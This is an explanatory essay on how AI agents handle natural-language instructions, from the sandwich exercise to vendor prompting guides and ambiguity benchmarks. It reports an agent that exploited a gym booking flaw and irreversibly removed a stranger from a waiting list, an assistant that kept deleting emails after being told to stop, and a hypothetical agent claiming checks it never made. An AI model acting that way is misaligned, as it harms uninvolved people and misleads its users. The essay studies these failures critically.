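# How AI agents follow, skip and misread instructions written in English

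## Instructions in English and the sandwich exercise

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools, sees the results and continues. People increasingly direct agents with procedures in ordinary English, such as steps for issuing refunds or a checklist for closing the month's accounts. Some of these are standard operating procedures (SOPs), the written step-by-step procedures that an organisation expects its workers to follow. An agent may skip a step, change the order, take a phrase too literally or read it in a way the writer did not mean. It may do this on one run but not the next, where a run is one complete attempt at the task, from the instruction to the final answer. The agent can then fail to carry out the writer's intent, meaning the result the writer wanted, including any unstated limits.

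Computing teachers were using a sandwich exercise to demonstrate part of this problem long before language models existed. Pupils write instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and the teacher follows them word for word in front of the class. In a World Book lesson plan for grades two to five, a teacher who reads "put the peanut butter on the bread" sets the whole jar on top of the loaf. A programming tutorial at UNSW, a university in Sydney, uses the same example with much older students. In *The PB&J example is sticky!*, Loiacono describes putting the jelly jar on the bread for undergraduate and graduate students in information systems, and ripping the bag apart when somebody shouts to open the bread.

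The origin of the exercise is unclear. Some early accounts are childhood memories of American schools that had Apple II computers and wanted a way to explain programming. Mary Pat (2000), in *Programming a Robot to Make a Peanut Butter & Jelly Sandwich*, recalls a third-grade class in Cobb County, Georgia, in 1983, where the pupils imagined a robot and wrote its instructions on a worksheet. *PB&J Humor* describes its writer's third-grade teacher, Mrs. Keltner, who collected the recipes and acted them out the next day, including putting the jar on the bread. By the late 1990s the exercise had reached universities. A page at HTW Berlin credits Lynn Andrea Stein of MIT with using the sandwich to explain sequential programming, and describes a college class in Malmö, Sweden, in August 1999. Rebelsky (2006) set the exercise at Grinnell College in Iowa. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's introductory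 course CS50, brought the ingredients to a master class in early 2014, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education. Some teachers use the exercise without computing. In a writing lesson from Education World, pupils swap directions, and the teacher marks each pupil on the sandwich their partner makes.

Most people now know the exercise from a video in which Josh Darnit, a YouTube creator, asks his two children for instructions without warning them that he will follow the words exactly. By March 2017 other parents were copying him, according to Neatorama's *Parents Are Taking The "Exact Instructions Challenge" With Hilarious Results* (2017). A later TikTok by Kay Sloan, a second-grade teacher, had 54.6 million views when The Daily Dot covered it in *Teacher covers herself in peanut butter to teach her class a lesson*.

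### A recipe in five lines

Mary Pat remembers the recipe most of the 1983 class handed in, and it is short enough to go through completely. It has two kinds of gap. Ambiguity is wording that allows two or more distinct readings, and underspecification is wording that leaves out a detail the task requires.

| Line | Ambiguous | Left out | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get peanut butter, jelly, and bread. | "Bread" could be a loaf or two slices. | Knife, plate, number of slices, where to look | Essential: this comes first. The three items can come in any order. |
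| Put peanut butter on bread. | The jar or its contents; set down or spread; on a slice, the loaf or the crust | Opening the bag, taking out a slice, removing the lid, picking up the knife, how much to use | Optional: lines 2 and 3 can swap. |
| Put jelly on bread. | On top of the peanut butter, or on the other slice | The second lid, wiping the knife | Optional: lines 2 and 3 can swap. |
| Put bread together. | One slice on top of the other, or side by side | Which faces should meet | Essential: this comes after lines 2 and 3. |
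| Eat sandwich. | The robot eats it, or the child does. | Whether the eater can safely have nuts | Essential: this comes last. |

Teachers report that students leave steps out of their instructions. Garry Hamilton, who set the exercise for programming students and had them act out their own answers, writes that one student never took the lid off the jar and another never picked up the knife. In Scientific American's home version, *Robot, Make Me a Sandwich!*, a volunteer told only to spread the peanut butter might use bare fingers and spread it on the outside of the bread bag.

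More detailed instructions close some gaps, but they get long. Mary Pat, who already had a computer at home and had done a little programming, filled both sides of the worksheet. Nine of the lines, beginning with "Find cabinet", were for getting the peanut butter from the cabinet to the table, and near the end the robot had to fetch several utensils at once because the instructions were running too long. The program would still have failed in a kitchen where the peanut butter was kept somewhere else. The guide to Darnit's video in PIAF's *Exact Instructions Challenge* similarly notes that instructions that work with the bread in one place on the table can fail with it in another. One remedy is to write out the cases. In *CSC 151.01, Class 01*, Rebelsky's students came up with instructions that had one branch for a bread bag closed by a twist tie, another for a plastic clip, and a third for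 anything else.

Some programmers on the wiki page where Hamilton described the exercise thought it unfair because it doesn't define how detailed the instructions must be. Getting a slice out of an open bag apparently counts as a single action, but getting one out of a closed bag does not, and nobody asks the pupils to describe the path of each finger. One critic concluded that the teacher must first hand out a list of permitted basic actions, since otherwise any instruction a student invents is valid. Hamilton's defenders fairly replied that an introductory exercise cannot do everything, but the critic's point also matters outside the classroom, because whether a recipe is complete depends on who is following it. English, unlike a programming language, has no defined set of basic operations, so a person writing for an agent has to guess which actions the agent can supply without help.

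### Four ways to get it wrong

The follower can also fail where the recipe is adequate.

An agent skips a step when it leaves out something the text tells it to do, such as adding the jelly. The forgotten lid is instead a gap in the recipe, because nobody wrote that step down.

A reordered step is one that the agent carries out earlier or later than prescribed. Reordering can be harmless, as when the agent adds the jelly before the peanut butter, but if it closes the sandwich before adding the jelly, the jelly ends up on the outside.

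An agent misreads a step when it takes the words in a sense the writer did not mean. Suppose the writer of line 3 wanted the jelly on the second slice, but the agent spreads it over the peanut butter on the first. The agent's reading is reasonable and not overly literal, but it is wrong.

Lastly, an agent can follow a step literally but defeat its purpose. Putting the jar on the loaf satisfies the words of line 2 but doesn't help make a sandwich. Similarly, if the only loaf in the cupboard is mouldy, an agent that uses it and carries on to line 5 has done everything on the list, because line 1 just calls for bread. This kind of failure can overlap with misreading, since the jar is also not what the writer meant by "peanut butter". A rough test is to imagine the writer's complaint. "That isn't what I meant by that word" suggests a misreading, while "yes, I wrote that, but obviously not with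 mouldy bread" suggests a step followed against its purpose.

The finished sandwich does not always show which of these has happened, or whether any has, so it helps to judge the steps separately from the outcome. Process adherence is how closely the agent's steps match the prescribed ones, whatever the final answer. A cook who puts the jelly on first has slightly lower process adherence but makes an identical sandwich, so the change hardly matters. In a bank whose SOP requires an identity check before any change of address, a clerk who changes the address first has broken the procedure even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

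### From the recipe to the agent

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a program that runs it in a loop. The program sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as search a file or send an email. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

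Suppose an agent is given the instruction "Find the March invoice, check the total against the order, then email the customer." On the first pass, the model might request a file search. The program runs the search and returns two invoices, one of them marked as a draft. On the second pass, the model picks one and requests its contents. The next tool call should open the order. If the model requests the email instead, and nobody has added a safeguard, the program sends it. In the simplest kind of agent, nothing in the loop tracks which steps are done, and the procedure is only text in the model's input, alongside the invoice and the search results.

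Ambiguity, literal reading and non-determinism are different reasons an agent like this might do something unexpected, though people tend to blame "ambiguity" or "randomness" without much care about which. Ambiguity is in the wording before anyone runs the agent. For example, "the March invoice" may mean the one dated March or the one for work done in March. Literal reading means doing what the words say without adding what the writer probably also meant. Non-determinism shows up only over repeated runs, when the same visible instruction leads to different outputs or actions. This happens partly because the model usually picks each piece of its text with some element of chance.

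Any of these can occur without the others. The teacher who puts the jar on the loaf reads ambiguous words literally but is entirely predictable, and would do the same thing tomorrow. An agent might interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way on a hundred runs, in which case the writer may never learn that the phrase had a second meaning. An agent might also skip a clear step on one run in twenty, which would be non-determinism that the wording didn't cause.

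The notes to CS50's *Lecture 1* describe a version of the exercise that falls between these cases. Several audience volunteers made sandwiches from the same instructions, and each interpreted them differently. This shows that the wording was open to more than one reading, but not that there was non-determinism in the sense used here, because no volunteer made the sandwich twice.

### Where the exercise misleads

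The teacher in the exercise is only pretending to misunderstand. In Scientific American's version, the volunteer probably knows how to make a sandwich but has to act as though the task were new. Rebelsky's 2006 handout describes the professor as a "malicious and clueless" follower of instructions, and Rebelsky (2014), in *CSC151.02 2014S, Class 01*, records that students noticed the professor was misinterpreting them intentionally. Dalrymple, in *Have You Seen This?*, quotes Darnit's son, who also noticed, giving up with "Sorry you ruined it on purpose!" A version from Minnesota State University Moorhead recommends putting out forks and spoons alongside the knives so that the robot makes more mistakes, and suggests having a lawyer play the robot.

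The students in the Malmö class were careful to have the bread taken out of the bag first and to specify a knife. The teacher, who admits to having "had to work hard to misunderstand" them, still buttered the top crust of the loaf and then, when told to turn it over, the bottom crust. Probably no amount of detail would be enough for someone so determined to misunderstand, but it would be wrong to conclude that an agent needs instructions that detailed.

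A language model's training text includes thousands of recipes and much other writing about kitchens. Given line 2, a current model will almost certainly describe spreading peanut butter on a slice with a knife, and it will take the lid off without being asked. PIAF warns adults who play the robot that they will find it hard not to interpret the instructions, because people naturally grasp what others intend. In this respect the model behaves more like the adult than the robot. The CS50 notes caution students that a C program, unlike a person, will not fill in assumptions when it follows instructions. Language models let users leave some of those assumptions unstated again.

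Agents lack the teacher's consistency. In the home version of the exercise, the writer watches for mistakes, fixes the recipe and tries again until a normal sandwich appears. That works well when the follower makes the same mistake every time. An agent may fill the same gap differently from run to run, choosing the final invoice on one and the draft on the next, so a few good trials are weak evidence that the instructions work. If an agent skips a certain step on one run in ten, and the runs are independent, a writer who tests the procedure five times has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing no failure.

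Failure is also easy to spot in the classroom, because there is jam on the floor and the children are laughing. But an agent that emails the customer without opening the order may still end its run by reporting that it checked the total and sent the email, so the job looks finished to the person who wrote the instruction. Only the record of tool calls would show the missing step, and people often delegate a task because they would rather not read such records.

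So the exercise introduces gaps in wording well, but it is a poor guide to what an agent will do with them. People draw different lessons from it. One reader who commented on an essay by Graham about working with AI blamed most failures on the person writing the prompt, but expected smarter models to cope with merely sensible instructions. Another jokingly suggested a restricted language that an AI could interpret without ambiguity, adding, "We could call it Python". The more serious reactions fall into three views. The first is that the agent should do exactly what the words say, so the writer has to close the gaps with better wording. The second is that the agent should work out what the writer meant and act on that, asking when it cannot tell. The third is that program code should fix which steps happen and in what order, and the model should handle only the parts that need language or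 judgement. This preference for code is in keeping with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's old objection to programming in English.

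## The case for doing exactly what the words say

The invoice agent shows the appeal of literal reading. It was told to find the March invoice, check the total against the order, then email the customer. Suppose the two totals differ by £40. An agent that tries to work out what the writer wanted could reasonably correct the invoice, hold the email back or send it with a note. A literal agent checks the total and sends the email, because the text contains only those steps. The customer gets a wrong invoice, but the writer can see within minutes that the instruction doesn't cover a mismatch, and can add "if the totals differ, stop and tell me" for all later invoices.

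People who favour literal reading, or literalists, can argue that a literal agent's mistakes are easier to deal with, even if it makes no fewer of them the first time. The writer can predict what the agent will do by reading the instruction, and can trace a failure to a sentence and correct it. The agent also does nothing unrequested, which matters more once it can spend money or delete records. If an agent corrects an invoice without telling the writer, the writer may not find out until the accounts fail to balance, and rereading the instruction won't explain why. Literal reading also keeps agents from making their own exceptions to an organisation's rules. A bank that requires an identity check before a change of address does not want an agent to waive the check because the customer seems genuine.

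Reading literally doesn't help an agent choose between two meanings of "the March invoice", since both are literal, and it doesn't remove the randomness in how a model produces text.

### How models became more literal

In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more freely. According to *Using GPT-4.1*, the company's guide for developers, if the model does something unexpected, one firm and clear sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct it. This is very close to what supporters of literal reading promise, though the claim comes from the vendor, which gives no figures for it. OpenAI does report that three short reminders raised the model's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by close to 20 per cent. The reminders were to keep going until the problem was solved, to use tools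 instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. The result suggests that a few plain sentences can change a lot, but also that developers may have to spell out something as basic as finishing the task.

Anthropic described a similar change in its Claude models. It told developers that it had trained the Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked the way earlier models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that earlier models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", while Opus 4.7 took them literally. It warned that old prompts could therefore give unexpected results and advised users to adjust them. Anthropic later wrote that Opus 4.8 does not silently apply an instruction about one item to another, or infer requests that the user didn't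 make. It recommended this behaviour for carefully tuned prompts and for automated work where developers want predictable results.

The Opus 4.7 announcement treats two changes as one. The model no longer skips parts of its instructions, so it follows more of them, and it no longer interprets them loosely, so it adds less to them. Hardly anyone would object to the first change, but people disagree about whether an agent should stop filling in what the writer left out.

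### Prompts that changed meaning

Read literally, "can you suggest some changes" is a request for suggestions, but many people who type it want the agent to make the changes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a general guide to the Claude models, warns that Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, and recommends giving an order instead, such as "Change this function to improve its performance."

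Problems with standing instructions are harder to catch because people often forget the instructions they wrote. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises users to reread old project instructions and scheduled prompts, since the model may now follow "be brief" or "skip the obvious parts" more precisely. Someone who wrote "be brief" to shorten a wordy model's answers could find that one that follows instructions more closely leaves out the caveats as well.

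An agent may apply an instruction about one item to that item only. If a writer describes the formatting of a report's first section and expects the rest to match, Opus 4.8 may format only the first section. Anthropic recommends stating the scope, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of a prompt that can go wrong with GPT-4.1. The model may leave out essential details or include too much, because "irrelevant" is undefined. The guide suggests asking instead for facts directly related to a named topic and excluding personal anecdotes, unrelated history and side discussions. This version is better, but "directly related" still calls for judgement. The problem in this example is vagueness, and reading the prompt literally helps little because the words don't settle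 what to do.

An agent can obey a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. OpenAI warns that if a developer tells an agent it must call a tool before answering the user, the agent may invent the inputs or send empty ones when it lacks the necessary information. OpenAI says this problem is not unique to GPT-4.1, and recommends adding an instruction to ask the user for whatever is missing.

These problems are all easy to fix once somebody notices them, and each can be traced to a particular sentence, as literalists would expect. But the companies presumably found most of them by running prompts and looking at the results, which is less impressive than predicting them from the text.

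### What the newer guides recommend

The move towards literal reading seems to have stalled in later models, and in some respects reversed. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's general guide listed "literal instruction following" as a distinctive trait of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence by itself, because most entries list only how a model differs from an earlier one, so an unchanged trait would not appear.

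Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends giving brief instructions rather than long lists of cases, and explaining the reason for a request. It also warns that skills (files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), when a prompt leaves something open, the model has to decide based on its best guess of what the user wants. A literalist would object that, as Anthropic acknowledges, Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

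OpenAI has taken a similar course, though its model asks more questions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Earlier models more often made an assumption and carried on. For developers who find the questions tiresome, OpenAI provides a sample prompt that tells the model to treat "can you..." and "I want to..." as instructions to do the work. By adding that one instruction, developers get the opposite of the literal reading of "can you suggest some changes".

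GPT-6 Astra infers a good deal, but OpenAI also describes it as better at following instructions than its previous models, and more sensitive to what it finds in skills and other files. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check those files, because unclear or conflicting guidance can make the model stop early. With another sample prompt, the agent names the file and quotes the instruction that made it pause, so the writer can see which sentence to correct, as literalists want. Even Opus 4.7 was never purely literal. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes it as handling ambiguity better than Opus 4.6. A model can apparently follow clear instructions more strictly and also handle unclear ones better.

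### What the writer has to supply

Literal reading moves work from the agent to the writer. For programming with Opus 4.7, Anthropic advises users to put the intent, constraints, acceptance criteria and relevant file locations in the first message. In its general guide, Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the organisation's habits, and suggests showing a prompt to a colleague with little context. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This test is sensible but not sufficient for a literal agent, because a colleague may supply a missing step without noticing, just as adults playing the sandwich robot struggle not to interpret their instructions.

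Business procedures have the same problem, because their writers rely on what the staff already know. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Japan, gives the example of a short SOP for buying an item. The employee must confirm that the expense is under $250, since anything over $250 is outside the procedure, and then ask the purchasing manager for approval. This leaves it unclear whether the procedure covers an expense of exactly $250. The SOP also leaves out how to reach the manager, which a person would find out by asking a colleague.

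The researchers wanted to preserve such knowledge so that developers would not have to add it again whenever the SOP changed. A language model turned an SOP into a skill, and a developer corrected and completed it. The system then compared the two versions to extract what the developer had added. It put clarifications of the business rules into the SOP and technical details into a separate file of "contextual knowledge". The model then wrote the skill again from those two documents, without human help, and a judge compared the result with the developer's version.

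In an early round with three workflows, a 32-line hiring procedure adapted from the job site Indeed grew to 110 lines with additions such as what counts as a business day and how to settle disagreements. With contextual knowledge included, it came to about 498 lines. An agent that follows instructions literally would need much of the added information.

The main result, a rise in functional equivalence from 12% to 58%, reflects a change in the information given to the judge, and does not mean that agents did nearly five times better with the extra knowledge. Both figures come from judging regenerated skills, with three attempts at each of eight workflows. A judge with a plain prompt found 12% of the skills equivalent to the developer's. A judge that could also see the contextual knowledge, and so could excuse differences which that knowledge explained, found 58%. The second judge also had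 a report that classified details partly by how consistently the model produced them from run to run, and without that report the figure fell to 29%. Out of 24 attempts, 12%, 58% and 29% are about 3, 14 and 7 skills.

Both judges were the same language model with different prompts, and they compared written skills rather than completed jobs. The study is therefore good evidence that SOPs leave out a great deal, but weak evidence about how well an agent would perform once somebody had written the missing parts down. When Nakayama and colleagues revised the SOPs in three ways, the knowledge they had already extracted covered 79.5% of the new gaps. This is encouraging for literalists, because it suggests that much of the missing knowledge may need to be written down only once.

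### The gym waiting list

Someone can write hundreds of lines of instructions and still leave out an important one. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an agent to book his gym classes, using OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it book much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, told him it had done so as a test, and could not put the person back.

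The security writer Bruce Schneier had been using this sort of case as a hypothetical in talks about AI "genies", which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) presents the gym case as a real example. The objection to literal reading is that "move me to the top" contains no words protecting the other people on the list, and a human assistant would not need any.

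The many outlets that carried the story were mostly retelling ABC's report, which relied on chat logs and screenshots from Andrew himself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). Some retellings contain errors. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew took the first place, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that the agent removed somebody from the class itself. But according to the agent's own message, which Tom's Hardware also quotes, it had removed the first person on the waiting list, and Andrew had moved from fourth to third.

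The accounts differ more importantly on what Andrew asked. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up. In Schneier's excerpt and The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, he asked whether it was possible, and the account from the Australian Computer Society (ACS) uses similar words. If he gave an order, the agent acted within its words but against its purpose. If he asked a question, as most of the accounts suggest, a literal agent would have answered it, but this one went well beyond the words by trying the idea out on a stranger.

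The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Hacker News and Willison (2026). Opus 4.6 came just before Opus 4.7, so it belongs to the generation that Anthropic described as reading instructions loosely. The case is therefore poor evidence that models that follow instructions literally are dangerous, and it may even count in their favour.

Australia's cyber security agency linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves an objective but isn't what the user intended. The incident doesn't fully fit that definition, because Andrew wanted to be first and ended up third. ASD (2026) also said that ambiguous instructions make unsafe or unexpected actions more likely.

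Aikido, a security company, later rebuilt the situation with an imitation booking site and the same model. The Hacker News reports that the agent got round the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. These results make Andrew's story more believable, but they aren't a fair estimate of how often an ordinary request would go wrong, because all ten opening prompts directed the agent to look at the workings behind the site. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class.

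### The sentence nobody wrote

A literalist would reply that somebody should have written the limit down. An editor drew that lesson in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, and now tells agents in every prompt to use only the options open to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone, and ask before doing anything irreversible. The editor concedes that this one sentence won't solve the wider problem.

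Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* is more critical of the idea that Andrew should have been more careful. It describes asking for a gym class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list" as "awfully specific". The TechRadar wording partly avoids this problem because most of it would work just as well for a restaurant or an airline, and a user can forbid irreversible actions without foreseeing the waiting list.

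The user doesn't have to write it, either. Anthropic warns in its general guide that Opus 4.6, without guidance, may take actions that are hard to reverse or that affect shared systems, and it supplies a paragraph telling the model to ask first. The people who build an agent could include that paragraph once for all their users, which is much more reasonable than expecting each user to think of it. They could also specify there how the agent should treat questions. Under Anthropic's sample wording for Fable 5, a model that receives a question reports its findings and stops, which would have suited Andrew. OpenAI's sample wording for "can you..." could instead lead an agent to act on the request, although a companion prompt makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible steps.

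A written limit works only if the agent obeys it, and Engadget mentions another assistant that kept deleting an executive's emails after repeated orders to stop. The agent must also recognise what the limit covers. Cancelling a stranger's place obviously alters somebody else's booking, but an agent could more easily miss that booking months ahead breaks a rule, because the gym's system accepted the request and only the website showed the restriction. A general limit is short because it leaves such cases to the agent, so a literalist who uses one still relies on the agent to interpret it sensibly.

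## The case for working out what the person meant

A writer who tells an agent to leave other people's bookings alone relies on it to recognise somebody else's booking. Supporters of the second view, that the agent should work out what the writer meant, think such reliance is unavoidable and that people manage it with each other all the time. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) gave the classic account of how they do so. He argued that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each person is expected to contribute whatever the shared purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and set out more specific maxims under it: give as much information as the other person needs and no more, be truthful, be relevant, and be clear.

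Grice thought similar expectations apply to practical help. A cook who needs sugar for a cake doesn't expect the helper to hand over salt, or an oven cloth while the cook is still mixing, though the cloth may be useful later. Suppose the cake is in the oven and the cook says, "That's been in for forty minutes." The cook has only stated a time, but the helper can reason that the remark would be pointless unless the cake might be done, and that the cook expects the helper to see this, so the helper goes to check. Something a speaker conveys this way without saying it is called an implicature. The cook can cancel this one by adding "but don't open the door yet".

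Most of Grice's examples are about exchanging information, and he acknowledged that the scheme would need widening to cover directing other people's actions, as instructions do. Grice's basic observation has held up better than his maxims, which later theorists have modified or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replaced with other principles of communication.

Grice also gives a reason to doubt that an agent can be purely literal. To know what somebody has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener must find out who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. The listener has to do this before working out anything the speaker implied. An agent told to find "the March invoice" must likewise work out which invoice the person means, even if it is built to follow instructions literally.

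### Why nobody writes everything down

A complete version of the invoice instruction would have to cover a missing order, a draft alongside the final invoice, totals that differ, a customer with two addresses, and a customer who already has the invoice. Five yes-or-no conditions like these give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. Most combinations need no rule of their own, but the writer would have to consider them to find the ones that do.

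The added rules need interpreting too. "If the totals differ, stop" doesn't specify whether a penny of rounding counts, or whether to compare the totals before or after tax. The writer can define "differ", but the definition will also need interpreting. A writer stops adding definitions when they can trust the reader to work out the rest, which a perfectly literal reader can't do.

Extra detail can also mislead a reader who doesn't read literally. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of a song. Readers conclude that the singing was dreadful, because otherwise the reviewer would have written "sang". A procedure that tells staff to open the invoice "using the mouse" may make them think the keyboard won't work. An agent trained on human writing could plausibly draw similar conclusions, though Grice's argument is only about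 people.

Agents may lack the shared knowledge that this approach depends on. For Grice, a listener works out an implicature from the words, the context and background knowledge, and both people must know or assume that they share these. A cook and a helper in the same kitchen mostly share them. A manager writing for an agent may not know whether it has seen last month's emails, and the agent may not know that the office always sends invoices on Fridays. The agent can reason well and still misread the instruction because it lacks a fact the writer took for granted.

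### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both companies have published long documents about how their models should behave, and both reject purely literal reading. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word may be too literal an answer. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so substantive changes would be too liberal.

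Anthropic distinguishes a person's request from the goal behind it and from standards the person might never think to mention, such as keeping a program in its current language. It also wants Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it counts needless clarifying questions on simple agent tasks as a fault. This is sensible, though the model must still decide which requests are genuinely ambiguous and which questions are needless.

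The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks the company's models to respect both the "explicit wording and underlying intent" of instructions. Its example of a misunderstood task is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. Deleting the files arguably fits the words, but it is a very poor guess at what the user wanted, and the user can't easily undo it.

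These documents are evidence of what the companies want, not of how their models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can also teach a model things that conflict with the spec.

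### Guess, ask, or proceed and say so

An agent that reaches an unclear step can guess and carry on, stop and ask, or carry on and tell the writer what it assumed. Occasionally it can satisfy both interpretations. Anthropic gives the example of a business that tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer who then writes in French. The business may have cared about the English or only about the formality, so Claude might answer formally in both languages. This doesn't work for a task like invoicing, because an agent can't send a customer two different invoices when it isn't sure which is right.

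Asking is better than guessing when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause, is greater than the trouble of interrupting the person with a question.

Suppose the agent finds two invoices that could be "the March invoice", and its best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Sending the wrong one would cost the business £60 in apologies and corrections, so guessing costs £6 on average. Answering a question would take £2 of the writer's time, so the agent should ask. With these costs, it should guess only if the chance of error is below 3.3 per cent (£2 divided by £60). If the writer has gone home and the customer needs the invoice tonight, the interruption might cost £20, and guessing becomes the better choice even at 10 per cent.

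Proceeding and reporting the assumption can be cheaper than either. The agent could draft the email without sending it and state at the top which invoice it used. If reading that line costs 50p and redoing a wrong draft costs £3, the average cost is 80p (50p plus 10 per cent of £3). The saving depends on the writer reading the note before the email goes out, because the note recovers very little of the £60 once the customer has the wrong invoice.

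This simple rule assumes that one answer will settle the matter and that the agent knows roughly how likely it is to be wrong. The second assumption is more doubtful. An agent that estimates its chance of error at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will expect a guess to cost 60p and will never ask, while the business loses an average of £6 per guess.

### Do models know when to ask?

Early research measured whether models could work out an unclear task. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test called AmbiBench from six small sorting tasks. Each sentence had two features that could determine its label. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" contains both a person and an indoor location. The model or human participant saw two sentences whose labels either feature could explain, then labelled a third X or Y. Some prompts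 named the feature that mattered, while others had "category withheld" in its place.

When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one task. OpenAI's two best models of the time came close, and the other models did poorly. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and the better models mostly scored around 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Another experiment gave no instruction, but participants saw up to twenty sentences and learned the right answer after each. One of OpenAI's models significantly outperformed the people, although every model scored well below what an ideal reasoner could achieve. Only models that were both large and trained on human feedback did well.

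These results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that by 2022 the best models could use clues to work out which of two simple tasks a person meant. But AmbiBench didn't let people or models ask which task was meant, as a sensible person would when the category is withheld.

*AmbiK* comes closer to the problem of when to ask. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of instructions for an imaginary kitchen robot with help from language models, and had people check them. Each pair has a clear instruction and an unclear one. For instance, "pour it into a ceramic mug" becomes "pour it into a mug" in a kitchen that also has a glass mug. The researchers sorted the unclear instructions by the kind of knowledge needed to clarify them.

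| Category | Share of pairs | What is unclear | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 42% | Which mug the person wants | Ask |
| Common sense knowledge | 42.5% | What to toast the bread in | Use the toaster, normally without asking |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to heat the food on | Use a microwave-safe one, normally without asking |

The categories are based on Grice's work on cooperative conversation. People expect a cooperative helper to know that vegetables need washing before they go in a salad, so the robot shouldn't ask, and anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so. People do ask for clarification, but not at every gap. Ivanova and colleagues cite earlier research in which clarifications made up about 11 per cent of exchanges when one person was following another's instructions, compared with about 4 per cent in spontaneous conversation.

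The researchers tested five methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller Llama models. Three of the methods, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, use a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The model produces several possible actions, and the method keeps a subset meant to include the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If one action remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, it asks. A simpler method, Binary, has the model give its best answer and label it certain or uncertain. The fifth method never asks and serves as a baseline.

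None of the methods worked well. The robot typically either never asked or always asked, whatever kind of instruction it had. In the preference tasks about objects, no method reached 20 per cent overlap between the options it kept and the options a person might really have been choosing between. Binary predicted the intended action more accurately than the statistical methods in most cases. The researchers think the models, especially GPT models, put far too much weight on their first choice, so usually only one option was left and the robot didn't ask. The agent in the invoice example makes the same mistake when it estimates its chance of error at 1 per cent.

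Ivanova and colleagues also checked whether each method kept more options for the unclear instruction in a pair than for the clear one. According to the paper's text, only LofreeCP did so in at least 10 per cent of pairs, but its table has KnowNo at 16 per cent with GPT-4 and 40 per cent with Llama 3. The highest score in the table is 44 per cent, for LofreeCP with Llama 3, so even if the table is right, every combination of method and model failed in more than half of the pairs.

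KnowNo had looked much better on the simpler tasks its inventors used. When Ivanova and colleagues repeated that test with GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked for help on 80 per cent of the 300 tasks and had a success rate of 79 per cent. By their count only 170 of the tasks were ambiguous, so at least 70 of its 240 requests for help were on unambiguous tasks. A robot can get good results by asking this often if the scoring doesn't penalise unnecessary questions.

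AmbiK's scoring is open to criticism too. It marks a method down for asking about any safety task, although the researchers accept that obvious questions are less of a nuisance when safety is involved. Under the cost rule, a question may be worthwhile even when the robot is 98 per cent sure, if the wrong plate could shatter in the microwave. The test also gives the robot no earlier conversation to draw on, and doesn't judge whether the robot's questions are good.

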